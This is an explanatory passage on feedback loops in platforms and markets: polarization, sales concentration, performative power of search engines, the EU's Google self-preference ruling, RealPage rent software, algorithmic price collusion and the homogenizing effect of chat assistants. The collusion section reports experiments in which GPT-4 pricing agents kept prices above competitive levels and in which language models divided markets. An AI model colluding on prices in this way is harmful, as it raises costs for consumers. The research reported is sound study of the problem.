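Limiting polarization is open to a moral objection even if the model is perfect. To keep the spread of opinion near a target, a platform has to decide how much its users should disagree and then choose content that moves them there. Users haven't agreed to this and probably wouldn't notice. Low variance isn't clearly good either, because a platform could meet the limit by creating consensus among people who would otherwise have kept disagreeing. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) shows that repeated retraining can have this effect if a platform's predictions influence opinions strongly enough.

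Every feed influences opinions. Even a chronological feed favors people who post often. Platforms therefore can't avoid some influence, but someone can accept the side effects of a ranking designed for another purpose and still object to a company that sets out to change what its users believe.

A better reply is to limit the platform's influence instead of the population's disagreement. Mariano and Frasca's penalty for moving people away from $x_{eq}$ partly does this. In the earlier table, a polarization weight of 7 leaves people's views where they would have been without recommendations, while a weight of 10 halves their disagreement. A limit on movement in either direction would rule out weights of both 6 and 10. However, the baseline is hard to find. If a feed has already shaped its users' views for ten years, preserving those views could also preserve the polarization it caused.

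A regulator could also set only an upper limit on the polarization a feed adds, without restricting disagreement from other sources. The platform would then have no target to steer people toward, although it could still comply by making their opinions more alike.

Mariano and Frasca's controller needs a running estimate of every user's opinion on every topic. If its owner replaced the neutral point in the polarization penalty with a view they preferred, the same system would spread propaganda. An exposure cap is harder to abuse because it needs far less information about individuals, but it doesn't control the outcome directly.

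Platforms could publish the rule and let users opt out, which would answer the complaint about consent. But the most polarized users might be the ones who opt out, and the limit would no longer cover them.

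## Search and recommendation: measuring power and concentration in a market

Online shops rank products much as feeds rank posts. A shop that knows nothing about a new customer should usually show her its best-selling products, since a product that many people bought is more likely to suit her than one that few did. If she buys one, its rank rises, which makes the next customer more likely to see it and buy it too. A few sellers can therefore end up with most of the market, even though every recommendation was the shop's best guess for the person who saw it.

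### How quickly sales can concentrate

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms or sellers hold most of a market. Competition authorities often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares:

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. Four sellers with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of sales score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. To add the feedback loop, suppose that each round's shares are proportional to the previous ones raised to a power $a$:

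$$s_i(t+1) = 100\,\frac{s_i(t)^a}{\sum_j s_j(t)^a}.$$

With $a$ = 1.2, the market develops like this:

| Round | Shares of the four sellers (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0, 30.0, 20.0, 10.0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 42.9, 30.4, 18.7, 8.1 | 3,170 |
| 2 | 46.2, 30.5, 17.0, 6.3 | 3,390 |
| 3 | 50.0, 30.4, 15.1, 4.6 | 3,670 |
| 5 | 58.9, 28.8, 10.5, 1.9 | 4,410 |
| 10 | 84.6, 14.2, 1.2, 0.02 | 7,360 |

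The second-largest seller gains a little in the first two rounds, so it has no reason to complain until later. A regulator who capped the index at 4,000 would find no violation until the fourth round, when the smallest seller would be down to 3% of sales. Enforcing the cap wouldn't bring that seller back if it had already closed.

The result depends on $a$. If $a$ is 1, shares stay where they are, and if it is 0.8, the index falls to about 2,840 in the first round and then approaches 2,500. A shop could estimate $a$ by checking whether the ratios between sellers' shares widen over time, but they would also widen if the leader's products were improving. To separate the two causes, the shop would have to randomize the ranking for some of its customers.

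### Do recommenders concentrate sales?

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the feedback loop between popularity and choice with 14,341 people in an online market for 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest were split into eight groups and saw their own group's download counts. Downloads were more unequal when people saw the counts, and more unequal still when the site also sorted songs by popularity. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but much of the remaining variation in songs' success was due to luck.

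That experiment tested popularity rankings that were the same for everyone in a world. Many shops instead use collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers bought. In 2009, Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar simulated such systems and found that they can concentrate sales even while each customer buys a wider range of products. Suppose four readers each buy two books by a different favorite author. Every author has 25% of sales, and the index is 2,500. A recommender then persuades three of the readers to replace one of their books with one by the fourth reader's favorite. Those three now read two authors each, but the recommended author has 62.5% of sales and the index rises to 4,375. If a survey asked readers whether they had discovered a new author, the recommender would appear to have increased variety.

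In a 2019 paper, Hosanagar and Dokyun Lee reported the same pattern in a randomized field experiment at a large North American retailer. Collaborative filtering made total sales less diverse, and recommendations based on purchases had a larger effect than those based on product views. Niche products sold more copies than they did without recommendations, but they lost market share because sales of popular products grew even more. This would count as harm under a limit on the concentration index, although the makers of niche products might prefer it to having no recommender.

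Gal Oestreicher-Singer and Arun Sundararajan reached a different conclusion in 2012 from data on more than 200 categories of books on Amazon. Sales were spread more evenly in categories where links between recommended books had more influence on demand. This could happen if links on the pages of popular books send readers to obscure ones. But the categories may have differed in other ways, so the retailer's randomized experiment is stronger evidence about cause, though it covers only one company's recommenders. A regulator should test another shop's system before assuming that it concentrates or spreads sales.

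### Limiting the power to steer

The concentration index depends on which firms the regulator counts as part of the market. Suppose one search engine handles 90 million searches a day and its rival 10 million, which gives an index of 8,200. If the regulator also counts 100 million product searches on a shopping site, the index falls to 4,550, although nobody's behavior has changed. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) also point out in *Performative Power* that opening an account on a platform is usually free, so a share of accounts is a poor measure of the platform's influence over account holders.

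They propose measuring that influence directly. A firm's performative power is the most it could change people's behavior or data, on average, by changing its algorithm:

$$P = \max_{f}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\, d\big(z_i,\,z_i(f)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $z_i$ is person $i$'s current data, and $z_i(f)$ is what her data would be if the firm took action $f$. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two are, $\mathbb E$ is the expected value, and max gives the largest average effect of any possible action.

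Suppose a video platform with 100 viewers is considering two changes. The first would make half of them watch one more hour of political videos a week and the other half one hour less. Total viewing would stay the same, but each person's viewing would move by an hour, so the average distance is 1 hour. The second would move only ten people, by 20 hours each, for an average of 2 hours. If these are the only possible changes, the platform's performative power is the larger average, 2 hours. An experiment that compares only group averages would show no effect from the first change, so such experiments give a lower bound on power.

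The formula contains no prices, market shares or list of competitors. A rival that the regulator overlooks still affects how people respond, and therefore affects the measurement. But the regulator has to choose the people, the actions and the outcome, and these choices can be as contentious as the boundaries of a market.

Power also determines how much a firm can gain from steering people instead of predicting them as they are. Hardt and colleagues prove that

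$$PR(\theta_{SL}) \le PR(\theta_{PO}) + 4LP,$$

where $PR$ is the performative risk, $\theta_{SL}$ is a model trained on past data, $\theta_{PO}$ is the performatively optimal model, and $L$ bounds how much the loss changes when the data move by one unit. If $L$ is 1 and $P$ is 0.01, even perfect steering can lower the firm's loss by at most 0.04. A cap on power would therefore weaken the incentive to steer people in any direction, without the regulator having to say which direction is harmful. The theorem covers prediction loss, but a firm might have other reasons to steer, such as sending customers to its own shop.

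Monopoly and competition affect this measure roughly as economists would expect. In a model where people change their data to get a good result from an algorithm, a monopolist's power depends on how much better its service is than the alternatives. If a video creator earns $100 from a recommendation and could earn $70 elsewhere, she will spend up to $30 changing her videos to suit the algorithm. The monopolist has the most power when it can personalize its rules, because it can then get each person to change as much as she is willing to.

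When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power falls to zero in equilibrium. Both already apply the most lenient standard they can sustain, and if one made its standard stricter, everyone would go to the other. This result assumes that people will switch for even the slightest advantage, but someone who has used the same search engine for ten years may not.

### Measuring a search engine's power

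Researchers can sometimes estimate power without running an experiment. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising, which compared ads whose scores put them narrowly in first or second place. Ads in first place got 0.0048 more clicks per view, a 21% increase over the rate in second place. If the ads one person sees don't affect what others click, this difference of 0.0048 is a lower bound on the search engine's power over clicks.

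Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran their own experiment on Google and Bing. They recruited 85 people to install Powermeter, a browser extension that could alter a page of search results before it appeared. For each new search, the extension randomly showed either the usual page or one of several altered versions. Some versions swapped two of the top three results, and others hid the ads or the boxes of shopping offers. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it collected 56,971 clicks, about 99% of them on Google.

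The first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when swapped with the second, a loss of about 44%. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points, well over half its clicks. Moving it to second place on a page with both shopping boxes and ads cut its clicks by 66%, compared with leaving it first on a page with neither. That estimate is less certain because shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2% of the data, fewer than 2,000 clicks divided among several arrangements.

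Whichever result appeared first usually got the most clicks. If a search engine used only clicks to evaluate its ranking, almost any order of the top results would therefore appear correct, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe these rankings as close to performatively stable. Google's original order was not arbitrary, though, because its first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when placed there.

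The researchers also show how to turn clicks into power over another company. Suppose a price-comparison site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive when it is one of the top two results. If a change in arrangement removes about 53% of clicks from those positions, Google can redirect

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.53 \approx 30\%$$

of the site's visitors. The 80% is realistic, since the European Commission reported figures of up to 82% for comparison-shopping sites in 2022. The 70% is an assumption.

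The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they don't represent all searchers. But the Commission had found a similar loss from a two-place drop in British data, so the main result is less likely to be peculiar to this group. A bigger limitation is that each change lasted for one search. If a search engine put worse results first for a year, some users might learn to scroll down or might leave, and its power would be smaller than these figures suggest.

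A more recent experiment shows that small changes can also affect how much people use a platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% in the week of the campaign and night-time use by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. These percentages measure a different outcome from the loss of clicks on Google, so the two can't be compared, and a legal cap on power would need a separate threshold for each outcome it covered.

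### Banning self-preference instead

Article 6(5) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, which the Act calls gatekeepers, to rank their own services more favorably than similar services from other companies. The rule draws on a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own comparison-shopping service. Google disputed the Commission's analysis of clicks, and the EU's highest court didn't settle the case until 2024.

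Under the new law, the Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove that anyone was harmed. On July 23, 2026, it fined Google €460 million for favoring its own services in search, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rest of the €890 million was for restrictions on app developers. The Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers shopping, flights, trains, lodging, maps, translation, sports results and games. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the Commission asked whether Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, whether other companies offer similar services, and whether Google gives its own more prominence.

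This makes the ban much easier to enforce than a cap on performative power, because an official can often see a breach by looking at a results page. The decision still came about 28 months after the rule began to apply to Google, long enough for a small rival to go out of business.

The fine was about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company. The stronger threat is a further penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. At the maximum rate, roughly €49 million a day, this penalty would exceed the original fine in ten days. The Commission would need to adopt another decision to impose it. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reported that a US trade official had warned the EU to stop penalizing American technology companies, so political pressure may affect how far the Commission goes.

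Google had 60 days to comply, either by giving rivals equal prominence or by ending the special treatment of its own services. On September 8, it began changing its European results so that rivals such as Booking.com can appear above its own services (Mehta, 2026, *Google Search is being forced to change*). The new design covers searches for hotels, flights, transport and products (Southern, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA*). Google warned that the quality of results would suffer, but all the figures behind the warning came from Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*). Outside researchers could check both this claim and the effect on rivals by randomly showing people the old or new design, much as Powermeter did.

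The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's AI-written answers to searches. The Commission is still discussing with Google how the same principles should apply to them. Tech Policy Press reported that one campaign group, the Initiative for Neutral Search, wants the ban to include both.

A ban on self-preference also leaves the loop between sales and rank in place. In the example with four sellers, the index would still rise from 3,000 to about 7,360 even if the shop owned none of them and ranked them all by the same formula. A separate order under the Act comes closer to addressing the loop. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) requires Google to share search data with competing search engines, because no other company can collect such data at the same scale. If rivals can learn from those searches, Google's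 larger audience should give it less of an advantage in improving its results. Google challenged the order in court in late September and asked the court to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

### What a cap on power would miss

A cap on each firm's power can miss harm that many small firms cause together. Suppose a single platform serving everyone has a power of 0.20. If ten platforms each serve a tenth of the population, each has a power of 0.02, well under a cap of 0.05. Hardt and colleagues show that if the ten collude, their power adds up to 0.20 again. The same combined effect could occur without collusion if all ten bought the same ranking software, a problem that also arises with pricing algorithms.

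Firms can produce a bad result even when they act independently. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the market approaches a performatively stable point as the number of similar firms grows. A stable point can still be harmful. In the biased coin example, the stable model widened the difference between two groups. A regulator would still need to limit the harm directly.

A cap could also penalize a service for being useful. People click on the first search result partly because it is usually a good one, and a search engine whose users ignored its ranking would have almost no power over them. Hardt and colleagues distinguish power from harm, and suggest using their measure to identify markets that deserve further investigation. That seems a better use of the measure than banning power above some level.

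Someone would still have to choose the level that triggers an investigation. Authorities already set similar thresholds. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with a concentration index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the Digital Markets Act identifies gatekeepers partly by whether they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A threshold for performative power would be harder to set because the measure depends on which actions count. In the search experiment, moving the top result down one place changed its share of clicks by 0.19, and moving it down two places changed its share by 0.27. Removing the result would change its share by 0.43. With a threshold of 0.25, Google could escape investigation if the regulator considered only one-place moves, so the rules would have to list the actions before the test.

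## Rent-setting software: price advice shared by competing landlords

In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents. According to the department, competing landlords agreed to share confidential data about their rents and lease terms with RealPage. The company used these data to train and run its algorithm, which recommended rents to each landlord based partly on competing landlords' data.

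If the accusation is right, the software creates a feedback loop in which landlords use its recommendations to set rents, and those rents become data for the next recommendations. A hypothetical rule, much simpler than RealPage's software, shows how this could raise rents. Ten landlords each charge $2,000, and every month the software recommends that each charge 1% more than the average of the other nine. If only one landlord followed this advice, its rent would rise to $2,020 and stay there. If all ten follow it, rents reach about $2,250 after a year, although no recommendation is more than about $22 above what the other landlords are charging.

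RealPage has pointed out that landlords are free to reject its recommendations. The Justice Department replied that rejecting one often took several steps, including a conversation with a RealPage pricing adviser, PBS reported. In the invented example, even if landlords adopted only half of each recommended increase, the loop would still raise rents by about 6% in a year.

### Why one recommendation can't settle the question

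Suppose two buildings compete for the same renters. The most a renter would pay each month for an apartment is a random amount between $0 and $3,000, drawn separately for each building. She takes the better deal if either apartment is worth its rent to her. Each occupied apartment costs the first landlord $300 a month and the second $600. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses this market, in different units, to explain its proposal for auditing pricing algorithms. The profits below are monthly averages per renter who looks at the two buildings.

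| Situation | First landlord's rent | Second landlord's rent | First landlord's profit | Second landlord's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | $1,500 | $1,650 | $479 | $343 |
| They coordinate | $1,800 | $1,980 | $513 | $361 |
| The first undercuts the second | $1,560 | $1,980 | $532 | $324 |

An inspector who saw a recommendation of $1,800 couldn't tell whether it was too high. If the landlords' costs were about $770 and $1,140 instead of $300 and $600, then $1,800 and $1,980 would be the competitive rents. Even an inspector who saw both recommendations would need to know the costs and how renters respond to prices.

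Coordination differs from competition in that each landlord passes up a profit. The first landlord could earn $19 more per renter by cutting its rent to $1,560, and would do so if it were competing.

### How much did rents rise?

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim used this kind of reasoning in the best-known study of the software's effect. They recorded by hand which property managers had adopted pricing software and matched this with data on US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They first found that the software made rents more responsive to the market. Buildings that used it raised rents more than other buildings in good times, but in bad times they cut rents more and filled more apartments.

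To test for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters respond to prices, then worked out what each building's costs would have to be if landlords were competing and if they were coordinating. In the example above, rents of $1,800 and $1,980 imply costs of $770 and $1,140 under competition, and $300 and $600 under coordination. If the costs implied by competition jumped whenever a nearby competitor adopted the same software, competition would be hard to believe, because a competitor's software doesn't raise a building's own costs. The data fitted coordination better, and they estimated that it added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment.

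In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $70 a month per affected renter, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. It used a similar model but assumed that landlords coordinated, so its estimate isn't independent evidence that they did. Both figures also depend on how renters would respond to rents that landlords didn't actually charge.

RealPage disagrees with both. One of its lawyers told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects." Calder-Wang and Kim's results for bad times partly support this, but they still estimate that coordination raises rents on average. Prosecutors cited a landlord that had raised rents more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software, but this is weak evidence without a comparison with similar buildings that didn't use it.

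### What the new rules restrict

The settlement that the Justice Department and RealPage proposed in November 2025 has separate rules for running the software and for training it. According to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, the software may use the landlord's own data and public information to recommend a rent for a particular apartment, but not confidential data from competing landlords. The Justice Department (2025) explained in a court filing that RealPage may still train its models on confidential data that are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in effect.

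The settlement also bars the models from estimating local effects for any area smaller than a state, according to Rental Housing Journal's *RealPage Agrees to Proposed Justice Department Settlement Over Rent Price-Fixing*. For instance, RealPage can't use pooled confidential data to learn that renters in one neighborhood will tolerate higher rents. It must also redesign features that held back rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor, but it pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing.

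New York went further with a law, in effect since December 2025, that forbids landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting data from several owners, analyzing them and recommending rents or other lease terms. California's law, in effect since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids companies to use a shared pricing algorithm that draws on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it forbids them to pressure anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes such lawsuits easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

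RealPage sued New York, arguing that its recommendations are advice and therefore speech protected by the US Constitution. On September 29, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the provision on recommendations. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, so the state must show a reasonable fit between the law and its goals. The judge called her decision a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage has urged her not to, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

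Local bans face the same challenge. In April 2025, a judge declined RealPage's request to immediately halt a ban in Berkeley, California, according to Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley’s AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025).

Renters have also sued for damages. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a case against RealPage and many large landlords, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). That is about a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimated renters lost in 2023 alone. If the estimate is right, settlements of this size would do little to deter coordination.

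### Would different data lead to lower rents?

None of these rules limits rents. A landlord who charged $1,800 on the software's advice could still charge $1,800 under all of them if the figure were set in a permitted way. Regulators have good reasons to prefer this kind of rule. A monitor can check which data enter a program without knowing anyone's costs, whereas a cap on rents would also restrict landlords whose rents are high because of their costs or a shortage of apartments in the city.

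Limits on data could also make coordination harder to sustain. A landlord that agrees to keep rents high can cheat by quietly offering new tenants a free month. Its rivals may never notice this in public listings, but software with access to the actual lease could reveal it. Without confidential data, landlords can offer secret discounts with less risk of being caught, and if enough of them do, rents fall.

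But the loop can continue with other data. In the example with ten landlords, a rule that used only 12-month-old rents would raise them by 1% a year instead of 1% a month. If the software used current advertised rents, which are public, rents would rise by the full 1% a month whenever landlords advertised the rents they actually charged. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, objected to the federal settlement on these grounds, telling Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. RealPage said the settlement's terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned.

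If landlords coordinated for several years, the records from those years contain few competitive rents. A model trained on those records would have to extrapolate how renters and rivals would respond to lower rents, and could keep recommending the high rents in the data.

A regulator could test whether the settlement works by comparing rents in buildings that use RealPage's software with rents in similar buildings nearby, before and after the change in data. If competition returned, rents in the comparison buildings would probably fall too, so this method would understate the benefit. Comparing cities where many landlords use the software with cities where few do would be better, although these cities may also differ in how fast they add housing.

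### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Limiting shared data may not stop sellers from keeping prices high. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists reported an experiment suggesting that pricing programs can keep prices high without shared data. Two programs set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, records how much each one earned in each situation, and gradually favors the best. The programs had no instructions to cooperate, and each received only the previous round's prices and its own profit.

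In the main setup, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. The programs usually settled on prices between the two, and their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in the next round, and both then raised their prices back over several rounds. The programs had learned this response, which made undercutting unprofitable.

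This took hundreds of thousands of rounds on average, far more than a landlord could wait for. Researchers also dispute the interpretation. Hartline and colleagues cite one reanalysis that found too little evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude, and another study in which similar prices arose because the programs hadn't explored enough alternatives. The difference matters less to a renter, who pays the higher price either way. They also cite a study of German gas stations, which found that prices in two-station markets rose substantially after both stations adopted pricing algorithms.

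Language models don't need the long training. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in a market like Calvano's. Within 300 rounds, the models were keeping prices above the competitive level. Their instructions never mentioned collusion, but small differences in wording affected how far above that level prices went. The models' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may not set the same prices. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, cite another experiment in which language models divided markets between themselves.

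Both kinds of program would comply with a ban on sharing confidential data. They would probably also be legal in the United States, where courts generally require evidence of an agreement before punishing firms for keeping prices high.

### Testing whether a seller could have earned more

Hartline and colleagues propose testing the prices themselves. Their audit relies on the fact that a coordinating seller passes up profit, as the first landlord in the table does. The money a seller could have gained by pricing differently is its regret, and the audit requires this to be small:

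$$R(c)=\max_{\sigma}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\big],\qquad u_t(p)=(p-c)\,x_t(p).$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $x_t(p)$ is how much the seller would have sold at price $p$, and $c$ is its cost. A replacement rule, σ, swaps each price the seller used for another one, such as $1,560 for every $1,800. The audit has five steps:

1. The seller's software picks each price at random from a set of possible prices, and logs the probabilities, the price it picked and the amount sold.
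2. The auditor estimates sales at each price by dividing the logged sales by the probability of that price, much as ELF reweights a bank's past decisions.
3. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most.
4. The auditor repeats this for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest regret, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.
5. The seller passes if this regret plus a margin of error is at most twice a target level.

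Suppose the first landlord shows $1,800 to 90% of renters and $1,560 to the other 10%, while its rival charges $1,980. In the first landlord's logs, 34.2% of renters shown the higher price rent, compared with 42.2% of those shown the lower one. After a cost of $300 per rental, the landlord earns an average of $513 per renter shown $1,800 and $532 per renter shown $1,560. Showing everyone the lower price would have earned $19 more for each of the 90%, so the landlord's regret is about $17 per renter overall.

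The auditor has to consider a different replacement for each price the seller charged. A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what one fixed price would have earned, but Hartline and colleagues show how a seller could get around it. In rental terms, the first landlord can recognize renters who would pay at most $1,500 for either building. It charges them $900 and charges everyone else $1,980, the same as its rival. This earns about $534 per renter, while the best single rent would earn $532, so the landlord passes the simpler test. But charging everyone else $1,800 instead of $1,980 would have earned it $573 per renter, which the full audit would detect.

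The audit doesn't require access to a seller's code or its rivals' records. But it can fail a seller that isn't colluding, because any seller that sets prices badly has regret. A landlord that kept rents low out of kindness could also fail, unless the regulator accepted that its costs were unusually low. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, reply that companies use pricing software to maximize profit and can choose from many algorithms that do it well.

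A bigger weakness is that regulators rarely know a seller's costs. If the regulator thinks the first landlord's costs could be $770, that landlord's regret almost disappears, because $1,800 would then be its best reply to a rival charging $1,980. In simulations with Q-learning, Hartline and colleagues found that sellers with high prices failed the audit when the regulator knew their costs precisely but could pass when it allowed a wide range of costs. They suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market. A regulator could also require vendors such as RealPage to log the costs each client enters.

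### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that sellers can keep prices high while maximizing profit and without the threats to punish undercutting that Calvano's programs used, though many economists have argued that this is impossible. In their model, one seller adopts a learning algorithm that would pass the regret test, and a second seller then chooses its prices to suit that algorithm.

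Suppose two landlords compete for renters who will each pay up to $2,000, apartments cost nothing to provide, and the cheaper landlord gets the renter. Competition would drive the rent to almost zero. Instead, the second landlord picks a rent at random each time, $2,000 with probability 60% and $1,000 with probability 40%, and never reacts to its rival. The first landlord's algorithm learns that $1,990 wins 60% of the time and earns $1,194 on average, while $990 always wins but earns only $990, so it settles on $1,990. The second landlord wins whenever it charges $1,000, which earns it an average of $400 per renter, and renters pay about $1,590 on average.

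Neither landlord has threatened the other, and the first has no regret. The second is also acting sensibly. If it always undercut $1,990, it could earn $1,980 today, but the first landlord's algorithm would learn to undercut it in return, and both would soon earn almost nothing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that such prices can be an equilibrium, in which neither seller gains by switching to a different algorithm. A law banning pricing algorithms that encode threats wouldn't prevent this.

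Hartline and colleagues answer that their audit would still catch the second landlord. It would measure that landlord's regret as $1,580 per renter, the difference between the $400 the landlord earned and the $1,980 it could have earned if the first landlord's prices had stayed the same. Both sides agree that prices become competitive if every seller has low regret. The regulator therefore has to audit every significant seller in a market, since exempting one could leave prices high for everyone.

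This reply shows how demanding the audit is for sellers. The second landlord fails the audit because it anticipated how its rival would react, which is ordinary business sense. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. The audit lets a regulator check whether a firm has followed such an order, but a legislature would have to decide that imposing the order is fair.

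Rental housing also produces too little data. If the software shows each possible price with probability at least π, the audit's margin of error is at most

$$k\,\bar p\left(\frac1\pi+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)}{T}},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ is the highest price, α is the accepted risk of error and $T$ is the number of rounds. With ten possible rents up to $3,000, a 1% chance of showing each and a 5% risk of error, the landlord would need about 170 billion renters to bring the margin down to $30, which is still more than the $17 of regret in the example. This formula covers the worst case, and a better test might need far less data.

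The landlord would also have to choose rents completely at random for about 10% of renters. The 2025 version of the audit drops this requirement by assuming the worst about prices that a seller didn't try. Since a lower price can't reduce demand, the auditor can assume that an untried rent would have attracted as many renters as the next lower rent in the logs. But if a landlord had never tried a rent below $1,800, the auditor would have to assume that every renter would have accepted $1,700. Hartline and colleagues consider their method better suited to online markets with frequent sales than to markets with few transactions.

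## Chat assistants: the combined effect of similar answers

People who take writing advice from the same chat assistant can end up writing similar things, just as landlords who use the same pricing software can end up charging similar rents. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an assistant for a story idea, and it suggests the same one to all of them, about a lighthouse keeper who starts getting letters from her future self. The idea is good and harmless, so every user is satisfied, but a magazine that receives all 1,000 stories has only one plot to choose from.

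Safety training and filters mostly evaluate one response at a time, so they wouldn't prevent harm from the combined effect of similar answers. More than a billion people use chat assistants, so a habit that nobody would notice in one conversation could narrow what a whole society writes and believes. Some of that writing then becomes training data for later assistants, which creates a feedback loop.

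### Measuring variety across users

Researchers usually measure variety by average pairwise similarity. They turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and average over all pairs of texts:

$$H = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} x_i\cdot x_j.$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts and $x_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, scaled to length 1. The dot product $x_i\cdot x_j$ is 1 for identical texts and lower for less similar ones, so a high $H$ means little variety. A single text has no pairs, so the formula divides by zero.

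In a simpler version, $H$ is the share of user pairs in which both users got the same idea. If all 1,000 users get the lighthouse, all 499,500 pairs match and $H$ is 1. If the assistant instead picks at random from 50 equally good ideas for each user, $H$ is about 0.02. The lighthouse could be one of those 50, so an auditor who saw only that answer couldn't tell which assistant had produced it.

A list of forbidden answers wouldn't help either. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) define a model's risk as the probability that it produces an output in a set of unsafe outputs. They acknowledge that this definition doesn't cover societal harms or harms from many interactions. If the lighthouse idea is outside the unsafe set, both assistants have zero risk. If a regulator adds it to the set, the first assistant will give all 1,000 users its next-ranked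 idea.

Kalai and colleagues' own safety method, consensus sampling, could reduce variety. It combines several models, some of which may be untrustworthy, and favors outputs that enough of them were likely to produce. Suppose each of three models suggests the lighthouse half the time and one idea of its own the other half, and the operator assumes that at least two are safe. If the operator picked a model at random for each user, two users would get the same idea a third of the time. Consensus sampling would give every user either the lighthouse or no answer, because no two models share any other idea. Kalai and colleagues accept this kind of loss, since a model with a uniquely brilliant answer could also be the malicious one.

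### Better one by one, more alike together

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. The usefulness score included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story.

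The stories were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea and by 0.72 points when they could get five, so offering more ideas did little to restore variety. Both increases are modest, equal to 11% and 9% of the range of scores among people working alone.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different companies also give similar answers. The researchers gave 25 language models the same 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each. In 79% of model-prompt pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so people using different assistants would still often get similar answers.

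These numbers are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2, but that was for answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. The answers still converge somewhat, since 61% of pairs in one of the original tests scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas.

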